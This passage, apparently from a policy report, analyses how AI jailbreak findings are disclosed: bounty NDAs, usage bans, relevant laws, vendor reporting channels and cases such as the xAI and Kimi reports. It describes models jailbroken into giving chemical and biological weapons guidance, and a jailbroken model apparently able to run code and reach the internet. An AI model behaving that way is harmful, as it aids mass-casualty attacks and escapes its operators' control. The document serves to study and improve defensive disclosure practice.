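| The public, before the fix | Nothing about the finding | Only that the finder takes part | Nothing until the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
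| The public, after the fix | Nothing, unless OpenAI consents | Still only that the finder takes part, unless Anthropic consents | The finding, at the agreed time |
| The rival developer | Nothing, unless OpenAI consents | Nothing, unless Anthropic consents | The jailbreak |
| A government | No published exception | No published exception | No NDA prevents it |

The OpenAI column assumes that the permanent programme keeps the NDA of the earlier rounds.

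Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say publicly only that they took part, whether or not they broke the model, so readers can't learn from their statements whether the safeguards held.

The rival's users remain exposed, perhaps for months, unless the sponsor passes the jailbreak on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the finder's position legally ambiguous. The finder could probably have reported the technique to both companies before signing anything, but after submitting it to one, telling the other may be a breach. By contrast, Anthropic promises in its separate policy for ordinary security flaws never to try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

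It is harder to tell whether a finder may inform a government, because the signed contracts may contain exceptions that the public summaries leave out. US trade-secret law gives some protection to a person who reveals a secret to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A chatbot's answer to a dangerous question doesn't necessarily violate any law, so a finder who only wants to warn a health ministry may not qualify. Breaking an NDA is normally a civil matter. The company could sue for damages or ask a court to order the finder to stop, and it could withhold the reward.

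### Do the NDAs outlast the danger?

The case for an NDA is strongest in the weeks before a fix, when a leaked jailbreak would still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, critics of the current contracts, accept this. After a fix, a company still has reason to keep its test questions and accurate answers secret. It may want to reuse the questions, and they reveal which steps towards a weapon its specialists consider important.

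The critics object to everything else the contracts cover. Once a jailbreak is fixed, saying in general terms that it existed, how serious it was and how long the fix took would give attackers little, and it would show users and governments how well the safeguards work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, says in their article that she can't see why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, particularly when payment isn't certain. The article also cites a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought the NDA "a lot to ask". These few comments don't show how many capable testers the NDAs deter.

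The critics' case is supported by the fact that Anthropic sets deadlines for other companies, after which it will publish flaws in their software, but gives participants in its biology bounty no such deadline. When its models find a serious flaw in another organisation's software, Anthropic currently gives the maker 90 days before it publishes. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days, or 45 for less serious ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

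Anthropic made the change partly because it no longer considers independent rediscovery unlikely, since a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. If the same is true of jailbreaks, an NDA keeps the honest finder quiet but does not stop the next one, who may be a criminal. In that case, secrecy gives the company time to fix the flaw but becomes less useful the longer it lasts. The comparison between software flaws and jailbreaks fails for the model's answers but holds much better for the fact that a jailbreak existed, and proposals for narrower NDAs separate the two.

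### Usage policies and bans

A finder who signs no NDA has still accepted the rules that come with a chatbot account. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing for harmful outputs violates developers' usage policies. Anthropic's policy, for instance, forbids users to jailbreak its models for harmful outputs without its authorisation. These rules cover testing, not publication, but a finder who posts the results publicly, even with redactions, admits to the test. The usual penalty is losing the account. The image-generator company Midjourney repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how readily its software reproduced characters from films.

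A bounty removes this risk. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model and safeguards, for authorised testing only. The contract that restricts publication therefore also permits testing, which may matter more to some finders than the money.

Some testers use a jailbreak only to get past the safeguards and find out what a model can do in cybersecurity. Anthropic now gives some of them approved access instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted users. To measure the effect, Anthropic had its Claude Opus 5.5 model attempt ten simulated multistage attacks five times each. Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the lowest level, meant for defensive work, they blocked 46 and the other four succeeded. At the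 middle level, which permits authorised simulated attacks, they blocked none and the model completed 34. Individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities may qualify for the lowest level but can't apply for the middle one, so a lone researcher has no approved way to see most of what the model can do.

### Computer-misuse law

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond one's authorisation, and obtain information from it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed what counts as exceeding authorisation. It held that a police sergeant who looked up a number plate for money, against his department's rules, had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. A person exceeds their authorisation by entering parts of a computer that are closed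 to them, not by using open parts for a forbidden purpose.

A finder who types odd prompts into a chatbot from an ordinary account resembles the sergeant. A prosecutor could reply that a safeguard is a closed gate and a jailbreak gets through it. Courts have not settled the question. The finder's position is weaker after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's computers after a written demand to stop. A finder who opens a second account after the first is banned could face the same argument.

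Since May 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and a later administration can withdraw the instruction. The instruction also concerns security flaws, and a chatbot's willingness to discuss nerve agents may not count as a security flaw.

The British equivalent, the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires that a person intends to gain access to a program or data and knows that the access is unauthorised. Parliament passed it without a defence for researchers. Section 3A, added later, makes it an offence to supply a program or data in the belief that someone is likely to use it to commit a computer crime. A person who posts a working exploit for unpatched software, expecting criminals to copy it, could commit this offence even without wanting them to.

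### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A company can sue without showing that anyone meant to infringe copyright. Bypassing these measures is a crime only if done wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses on the advice of the Register of Copyrights.

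In the 2024 round, supporters of AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias and other harmful outputs of generative AI. The Librarian refused that October. The Register accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms; the exemption would not, for example, have restored a banned account.

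The refusal did not make red teaming illegal, but researchers still cannot be sure whether a given jailbreak counts as getting round an access control. A standing exemption protects good-faith security research, but it covers tests on someone else's computer only if the owner authorises them. Commercial chatbots run on their developers' computers, so the developer would have to authorise the tests.

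### Export controls

The main US export rules restrict the transfer of certain technical knowledge as well as goods. Telling a foreign colleague how to make a controlled item can require a licence, even if both people are in the same American laboratory. Authorities can impose civil penalties for an innocent mistake, while a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation and can bring up to 20 years in prison.

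These rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can freely read, including posts on public websites. A finder might therefore be allowed to publish a chatbot's detailed answer even though emailing it to one foreign expert for checking could break the rules. The separate rules for military items, including some chemical and biological agents, have a narrower exemption that doesn't list internet posts, so a finder can't assume that publishing online is always exempt. The government has also applied export controls to a model itself, Fable 5, and lifted them on 30 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

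The law on nuclear weapons is stricter. The US Atomic Energy Act restricts data on their design unless the government has declassified it, and some read this to cover even data that people work out for themselves. Passing the data on is a crime only if the person intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe that this will happen. In 1979, the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* from publishing its article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

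### Laws on weapons instructions

A 1999 US federal law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach people how to make or use an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about doing so. It applies only if the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence or knows that the recipient is planning one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2003 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website with bomb-making information, pleaded guilty under this law and received a year in prison.

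A finder who posts dangerous output as a warning lacks that intent, even if the post is reckless. The law treats the finder differently if a stranger writes that they want to attack a crowd and the finder sends them the missing steps. The law therefore does little to restrain careless but well-meaning posts, which may do as much damage as malicious ones.

Section 58 of the UK Terrorism Act 2000 applies to anyone who collects, records or possesses information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, and since 2019 to anyone who views it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors must show that the person knew what kind of information it was, but don't have to prove a terrorist purpose. A British finder might commit the offence by saving a chatbot's answer, before deciding whether to publish it.

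The law provides a defence of reasonable excuse, which expressly includes journalism and academic research. If the accused puts forward enough evidence of an excuse, the prosecution has to disprove it. The list of excuses is open, so a hobbyist who kept an answer to report it could argue that this was reasonable too, but might have to persuade a jury. In 2017 Josh Walker stood trial for keeping part of *The Anarchist Cookbook* after using it in a role-playing game at his university, and the jury acquitted him.

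Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 can apply to a finder who publishes material useful to terrorists and either intends to help them or is reckless about doing so. The material must also appear to its readers to be there wholly or mainly for use in terrorism. That requirement should protect an ordinary warning with a redacted screenshot.

Researchers who measure uplift through laboratory experiments face a further limit. Under 18 U.S.C. 175, it is a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, such as genuine research. Possessing the most dangerous pathogens also requires government registration. Using a stand-in virus, as Hong and colleagues did, keeps a study well outside these rules but leaves the real weapon untested.

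No researcher is publicly known to have been prosecuted in the United States or Britain for jailbreaking a chatbot or publishing a jailbreak. This offers some reassurance to people who test carefully and redact what they post. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who published a working weapons recipe, because no researcher is known to have published one.

### What safe harbour would change

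Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in 2024 with two parts, a legal promise not to sue and a technical promise not to suspend accounts. To keep malicious users from claiming this protection, a company could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies, or offer an independent appeal after a ban.

A developer can't promise that the state won't prosecute, but its clear authorisation would remove most of a computer misuse case, because those offences depend on unauthorised access. Authorisation wouldn't protect a finder from liability under section 58, section 842(p) or the export rules, which don't depend on whether the developer agreed to the test. It also wouldn't override an NDA.

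In its security bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that it judges, at its sole discretion, to be in good faith and within the rules. The policy doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but invites people to report them by email, and it is unclear whether the promise covers those who do. Anthropic says it fully supports finders' right to publish, but they must wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw. HackerOne's record of the policy has a field for an AI-specific safe harbour, which is blank.

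OpenAI's bounty rules on the platform Bugcrowd, as of July 2024, went further by promising safe harbour for research on model issues that followed its policy, even though OpenAI accepted no such reports through the bounty and paid nothing for them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, so a finder who tests their models can't safely assume that a promise written for ordinary security research applies.

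## What happens to a finding that is reported privately?

A finder who has signed no contract can still warn the developer privately if the developer has a way to receive reports, but many AI companies don't. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities and found no way to report a flaw to 96 of them.

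### What 264 vendors accept

The researchers took their list of vendors from the product directories of Gartner, a market-research firm. For each vendor, they searched bounty platforms, search engines, the company's website and the text files in which many sites name a security contact. They recorded which AI flaws each policy accepted or refused. To check their classifications, two of them independently classified the same 100 passages and agreed closely. They also compared archived versions of the policies, up to August 2025.

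| Result | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor has no reporting channel | 96 of 264 vendors | 36% |
| Vendor's policy mentions AI flaws | 48 of 264 vendors | 18% |
| Policy accepts jailbreaks | 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaks | 27% |
| Policy accepts harmful output | 10 of 22 mentions of harmful output | 45% |
| Policy accepts prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model) | 10 of 14 mentions of prompt injection | 71% |

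The 27% is not a share of companies. Only three of the 264 vendors, about 1%, expressly accept jailbreaks, but this may understate how many would accept them, because a policy can cover AI without mentioning it. The coding tool Cursor has a policy that doesn't mention AI, yet the company has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. The study also had no access to private bounties, where OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their work on jailbreaks.

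Companies that make the underlying models did better than the rest. Only 8% had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws. The worst category was data-science platforms, which few members of the public use, so the 36% figure overstates the difficulty for someone reporting a chatbot finding.

Vendors most readily accept reports of flaws that would be serious in any software. Unauthorised access to data is in scope in all nine mentions of it. Piao and colleagues found a typical reason for treating jailbreaks differently in Google's published policy, which says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a sensible test for ordinary software, where the usual worry is that one customer might read another's files. It fails for weapons instructions because the potential victims are outside the session and may never have used the chatbot.

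### Where a jailbreak report can go

The large developers offer very different routes for reporting a finding outside the NDA bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed these companies in August 2026, and Piao and colleagues classified some of them a year earlier.

| Developer | Route outside the NDA bounties | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No place to explain the method, and no promise of action |
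| Meta | No specific route identified | Its bounty excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | A safety email address | Its bounty excludes problems with the model itself |
| OpenAI | A separate, unpaid channel for problems with models | Its public bounties exclude jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | A public form for biological jailbreaks, an open programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks, and email | No guaranteed answer to the form and no payment in the cyber programme |

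SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that researchers had already earned more than $430,000 for flaws in Google's AI products when the company launched a dedicated bounty programme. Google excluded jailbreaks from the programme but encouraged people to report them through the product.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried reporting privately. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. There is also a legal form, where the user explains why the content is unlawful in their country. Both routes are for reporting a particular answer, but someone with a universal jailbreak needs to explain a technique that produces many. An engineer who received only the answer might block it and leave the technique working.

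### The report to xAI

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper had a universal jailbreak for a model made by xAI, as the company was then called. The company's bounty terms directed reports about models to its safety address, so he wrote there. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply.

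He described the episode publicly ten months later but left out the method. His own account doesn't establish what happened inside the company, where someone may have read the email and fixed the flaw without telling him. He also didn't report having the guidance tested, so its uplift is unknown.

Judging by later tests, the company probably did not make a thorough repair. In July, FAR.AI (2026) reported in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* that a search using publicly documented techniques had found 448 universal jailbreaks in the company's Grok 4.5. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. Grok 4.5 is a newer model, and Barton-Cooper's technique may not have been among the 448. But the result shows that nine months after his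 report, the company's model was still vulnerable to attacks that other developers had learned to stop.

The same search found 249 universal jailbreaks in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and none in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies that pay for jailbreaks did much better than the two that exclude them from their bounties. Four models are too few to show that the bounties made the difference, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards is likely to spend on bounties as well. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, so the leaderboard isn't independent support for his and Barton-Cooper's argument.

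### The reports to Moonshot

Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, had more success with Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, but only after going public. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (bdnews24, 2026) describes the sequence of events, drawing on the BBC's reporting.

In July 2026 Mindgard found that it could jailbreak two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and get them to discuss making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would then give unprompted advice on other harmful subjects. Mindgard also believed that an attacker could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computers behind it and reach the internet from there.

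Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and wrote again a week later. On 12 September, 47 days after the first email, it published a blog post. Mindgard says Moonshot made contact only when the BBC asked Moonshot for comment that month. According to *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, Garraghan defended the post by saying that his firm had warned Moonshot first and had withheld the essential details of the jailbreak.

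Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was talking to Mindgard and had begun an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests. Both companies could be right, because a model might refuse 99 of 100 dangerous questions asked directly and still answer all 100 once jailbroken. The high refusal rate would contradict Mindgard's finding only if Moonshot's tests included strong jailbreaks, and the company hasn't said whether they did.

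Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* points out that Mindgard did not establish whether Kimi's advice on weapons or assassinations would work. Mindgard claims that the safeguards should have prevented the conversation. Supporting that claim doesn't require a laboratory, but it leaves H, the harm that misuse would do, almost unknown. Mindgard also sells the kind of testing that the story advertises, so it has a reason to want publicity, and readers have a reason to be careful about its more alarming descriptions.

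### The threat to publish

Software researchers' standard response to a company that ignores them is to set a deadline and publish when it passes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days and, like Anthropic, usually waits another 30 days after a patch before it releases the technical details. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, though it allows a short extension when a patch is nearly ready. Nobody can enforce a similar deadline on Google for jailbreaks of its own chatbots.

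There is good evidence that publication speeds up repairs. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) compared how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after the flaws became public. Among vendors that had not yet fixed a flaw, those whose flaw had become public were almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. The study measured the effect of actual disclosure, and a threat to disclose should work similarly only if the vendor believes it.

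A company under such a threat has an incentive to fix the flaw when

p × R > C

where p is the chance that the finder will publish if nothing happens, R is the damage that publication would do to the company, and C is the cost of the fix. Here are four cases in invented units, each with a fix that costs 10.

| What the finder could publish | p | R | p × R | Does the threat justify the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
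| Full details of an ordinary software flaw | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| A working jailbreak with weapons instructions | 0.01 | 200 | 2 | No |
| A redacted post that nobody notices | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | No |
| A redacted post that the press takes up | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 | Yes |

Publishing the weapons jailbreak would hurt the company four times as much as publishing the software flaw, but it is a much weaker threat because the company knows a responsible finder won't carry it out. Under the decision rule for posting, a larger H is a stronger reason to withhold, so a responsible finder's leverage falls as the danger rises. Unfortunately, a reckless finder keeps their leverage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws as an example of what can happen when a vendor makes legal threats or breaks its promises.

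The inequality leaves out the company's other reasons to act. A developer may fix a weapons jailbreak because its staff don't want to help a terrorist, or because a government would be angry if they did. The lost threat matters most at companies where these motives are weak.

The Kimi case fits the two redacted rows fairly well. Two private emails got no reply, but a redacted post and a call from the BBC led to a reply, an internal review and talks. The coverage dates the BBC's approach only to September, so it is hard to separate the effect of the call from that of the post, though Mindgard's account suggests the post alone would not have been enough. If so, a redacted post gives a finder leverage mainly when a journalist takes an interest, which most hobbyists can't count on.

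It is also unclear how much the pressure achieved. By the end of September, Moonshot had announced a review but no fix. Kimi is an open-weight model that anyone can download, so Moonshot cannot fix the copies people already have. A deadline would have done little about those copies even if Mindgard had been willing to publish everything.

Some professional testers try to protect their leverage over developers in advance. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers early warning of universal jailbreaks and of severe weaknesses in fields such as biology. It also reserves its freedom to publish, partly so that developers keep an incentive to fix what it finds. A policy like this makes a threat to publish a redacted post more credible because the tester has committed to it before any dispute. It can't make a threat to publish a full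 weapons recipe credible, since its stated purpose is to reduce harm.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced, about a week after each report, which company and product the report concerns and when the disclosure deadline falls, without describing the flaw. This milder form of pressure would suit findings about dangerous chatbot capabilities better, although attackers could still learn from such a notice which model to try.

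### Why a company might not answer

Some private reports go unanswered because anyone can email a developer claiming to have found a dangerous jailbreak, and most such claims are probably worthless. AI developers have not published figures, but the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, have. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in July 2025 that only about 5% of the year's security reports had turned out to be genuine flaws, while about 20% looked like low-quality text from AI tools. At that rate, an AI developer would have to examine about 20 reports to find one that mattered. Weapons reports are harder to check than most because they need specialists.

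The policies that Piao and colleagues collected reflect this problem. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrated impact as a reason for refusing AI reports, and five said that researchers could not reproduce the flaws reliably. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, so an engineer who tries a reported jailbreak once and gets a refusal could dismiss a real finding. The effort of checking justifies a slow reply, but it doesn't justify ignoring Barton-Cooper, who sent screenshots of several answers, or Mindgard, a professional testing firm that wrote twice.

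Another common defence is that jailbreaks have no simple patch. In its policy, OpenAI called model problems unsuited to bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly." Changing a few lines of code can often fix conventional software, but fixing a model may require retraining it or its filters and then checking that they don't refuse harmless questions. Google likewise holds that such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines.

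Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. They say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, which supports the developers' claim that nobody can stop all jailbreaks. But two of the four models in FAR.AI's search withstood all the known techniques, which makes it hard to use that claim as a reason for leaving those techniques unblocked. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that testers have since found a universal jailbreak that got one of those two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks.

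Fear of liability is a less respectable motive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone prove negligence in court. If a company confirms in writing that its chatbot gave correct instructions for a weapon, and an attacker later uses similar instructions, the victims' lawyers would want that confirmation, which wouldn't exist if the company had never investigated.

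OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, has been cited as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI later withdrew its support after public criticism, and Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. The episode shows that at least one developer wanted protection from lawsuits, but not that any developer ignored a jailbreak report because of liability concerns. No one has produced an internal document showing that this happened.

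It isn't clear that the legal incentive favours silence, and liability could push a well-advised company towards answering. Even an unanswered report leaves a record, because an automated reply proves that the company's system received the warning. A jury might think worse of a company that ignored a warning than of one that investigated and fixed the flaw too slowly. In the xAI case, an understaffed inbox explains the facts at least as well as legal caution does.

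### Reports that led to a fix

The best-documented quick fix followed a report from a government body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it had fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT agent within one business day of the center reporting them. Combined with a way of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI also said that the UK AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some of those reports led to changes in its filters or enforcement.

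These examples show that a private report can lead to a quick fix, but the conditions were favourable. Both bodies had an agreement with OpenAI and direct contact with its engineers, and the flaws that took a day to fix were mostly conventional. FAR.AI's experience is closer to what a well-connected outsider can expect. Gleave and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, choose their own timetable and don't guarantee action. The two have often had to contact people they know on the right team, which a stranger can't do.

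Piao and colleagues describe an older case in which Boucher and others told the makers of several commercial language systems that a single invisible character could disrupt them. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

The public record probably makes private reporting look worse than it is, because a finder whom a company ignores has a grievance and is free to write about it, as Barton-Cooper did. A finder whose report led to a fix within a week has less to complain about and may have signed an NDA that forbids mentioning it. Companies could correct the impression by regularly publishing how many jailbreak reports they receive and how long fixes take, but they don't. The known failures show that private reporting can fail at large companies, but not how often.

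### Who hears about a successful report

When a report succeeds, the developer learns of the finding first and decides who else does, and its competitors may be next. As of June 2026, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole 2026). All six signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about AI risks. According to *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, threats from people who try to manipulate the models, and dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

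If an NDA stops a finder from warning other developers, the company that received the report can still share the technique through the Frontier Model Forum. This sharing is voluntary, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and a member might reasonably hesitate to show rivals how its model failed.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum say they share findings with each other. The Forum's *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks among the material exchanged but gives no numbers, so an outsider can't tell whether members pass on most of the serious reports or only a small selection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use this channel heavily and to publish how much they use it.

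The clearest outside evidence of the channel in use concerns model copying rather than jailbreaks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors who train their own models on the answers of American ones. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Copying costs all three companies money, so each gains directly from cooperation. A company that first receives a report of a jailbreak has much less reason to tell a rival whose model is also vulnerable, apart from concern for the public and the hope that the rival will do the same in return.

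The Forum is also trying to give its members a common way to describe what they share. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, open for comment until 21 December 2026, scores cyber jailbreaks from zero to three on four measures that closely match those of Anthropic's scale. It treats capability gain as the most important measure. The Forum advises against relying on the draft yet, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. A shared score would help recipients decide which warnings to read first, but it wouldn't require anyone to send them.

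SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, are not members of the Forum. If a finder tells OpenAI about a jailbreak that also works on Grok and Kimi, OpenAI could share it with five other companies under the Forum's agreement, but it would not reach SpaceXAI or Moonshot that way. The finder would have to write to them separately, if no NDA prevents it, and the two known attempts to do that went badly.

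The developer may also tell a government agency about the finding. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer can voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or on early results from its own red teaming. The developer chooses what to include, and the briefing may be informal. Officials who haven't heard about a jailbreak therefore can't assume that nobody has reported one to the developer.

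The chatbot's users usually hear nothing about a privately reported jailbreak, because the developer can block it on its own servers without explaining what changed. Even the person who reported it may learn of the fix only by trying the jailbreak again and getting a refusal.

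## Do malicious finders keep working methods to themselves?

A criminal or terrorist who finds a jailbreak wants it to keep working, whereas a finder who reports one privately wants the developer to block it. Keeping it working usually means keeping the developer from learning about it. A public post could make a method useless within hours, and could also get its author's account banned or lead the police to them. On this reasoning, malicious finders should hardly ever publish what works, though some have reasons to sell it or share it with allies.

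### Lifetimes of secret software flaws

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes the same incentive in software security. Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker or sell it to someone who wants to exploit it, and malicious buyers almost always pay more. But someone else may already know about the flaw, and the chance that another person finds it and reports it to the maker grows every day.

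How much a finder gains by keeping quiet therefore depends on how long a flaw stays secret and how often someone else discovers it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, measured both for more than 200 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker learns of them. The flaws came from a private research group. On average, 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. Outsiders rediscovered only 5.76% of them within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days.

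Some people in the trade think these lifetimes are overestimated. Logan Brown, whose company Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days, told Motherboard that in his experience they last about a year on average and three years at most (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). His recollection is weaker evidence than a dataset, but the dataset came from a single group, whose zero-days may not have been typical.

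Herr and colleagues found higher rates of rediscovery. They collected more than 2,600 serious flaws in the web browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of these flaws. Among the three largest products, the share ranged from 10.8% for Chrome (195 of 1,798) to 21.9% for Android (77 of 352).

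The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Ablon and Bogart looked at whether flaws in one private collection became public, while Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw. A private collection kept for attacks may also contain flaws that are harder to find. Herr and colleagues expect their figures to be too low because they could count only people who reported a flaw before the patch came out, so they missed any criminals who found the same flaw and used it secretly.

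### Why a jailbreak may be harder to keep secret

Every use of a jailbreak on a hosted chatbot passes through the developer's servers, which gives the developer a chance to notice it, whereas a software exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the software's maker usually can't see it.

Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of noticing the jailbreak each time someone uses it, and blocks it immediately after noticing. The jailbreak then lasts for 100 uses on average, however many people share those uses. If each person uses it twice a week, the more users it has, the sooner it will be blocked on average.

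| Who has the jailbreak | Uses per week | Expected life |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 2 | 50 weeks |
| A group of 20 | 40 | 2.5 weeks |
| A forum with 1,000 active users | 2,000 | About 8 hours |

A lone criminal who posts the jailbreak on the forum gives nearly all of those 100 uses to strangers. A terrorist group loses less by sharing it among its members, because they work towards the same goal. A seller can charge for each use.

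A developer may do worse than in this example, because it may notice suspicious prompts without working out how to stop them. Some developers also offer business customers a service that does not retain their prompts, which makes later investigation harder. If an attacker downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi and runs it privately, the developer sees nothing.

Attackers may also gain less from keeping a jailbreak secret because replacements can be easy to find. The UK AI Security Institute needed only ten minutes to break one leading system, so an attacker had little reason to guard a method for that system or pay much for one. Attackers have much more reason to hoard methods for a system that takes an expert many hours to break.

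### Four accounts of silent use

Investigators and journalists have described several groups of people who used chatbots for dangerous work without publishing it. Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in November 2025. In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on people who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and a Cambridge researcher published interviews with former members of Boko Haram. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers five biology projects.

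| Case | Who discovered it | How long it had gone on | Evidence of intent to harm | Was a jailbreak needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five biology projects using Claude | Anthropic | Several weeks for one project; mostly not stated | None claimed | Apparently not |
| Espionage campaign using Claude | Anthropic | Unclear | Yes, the operators attacked real targets | Yes |
| Poison and bioweapon questions to ChatGPT | OpenAI; the press made it public | From summer 2025 | One user reportedly said he meant to kill his parents; otherwise unclear | Apparently not in many cases |
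| Boko Haram's use of several chatbots | An academic who interviewed former members | Training reportedly began in 2023 | Yes, by the members' own account | Reportedly, for some requests |

#### The biology projects

One investigation began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was due to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude.

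Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged most of the help clerical. A customer of a different reseller used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins for state-supported programmes, largely with medical aims.

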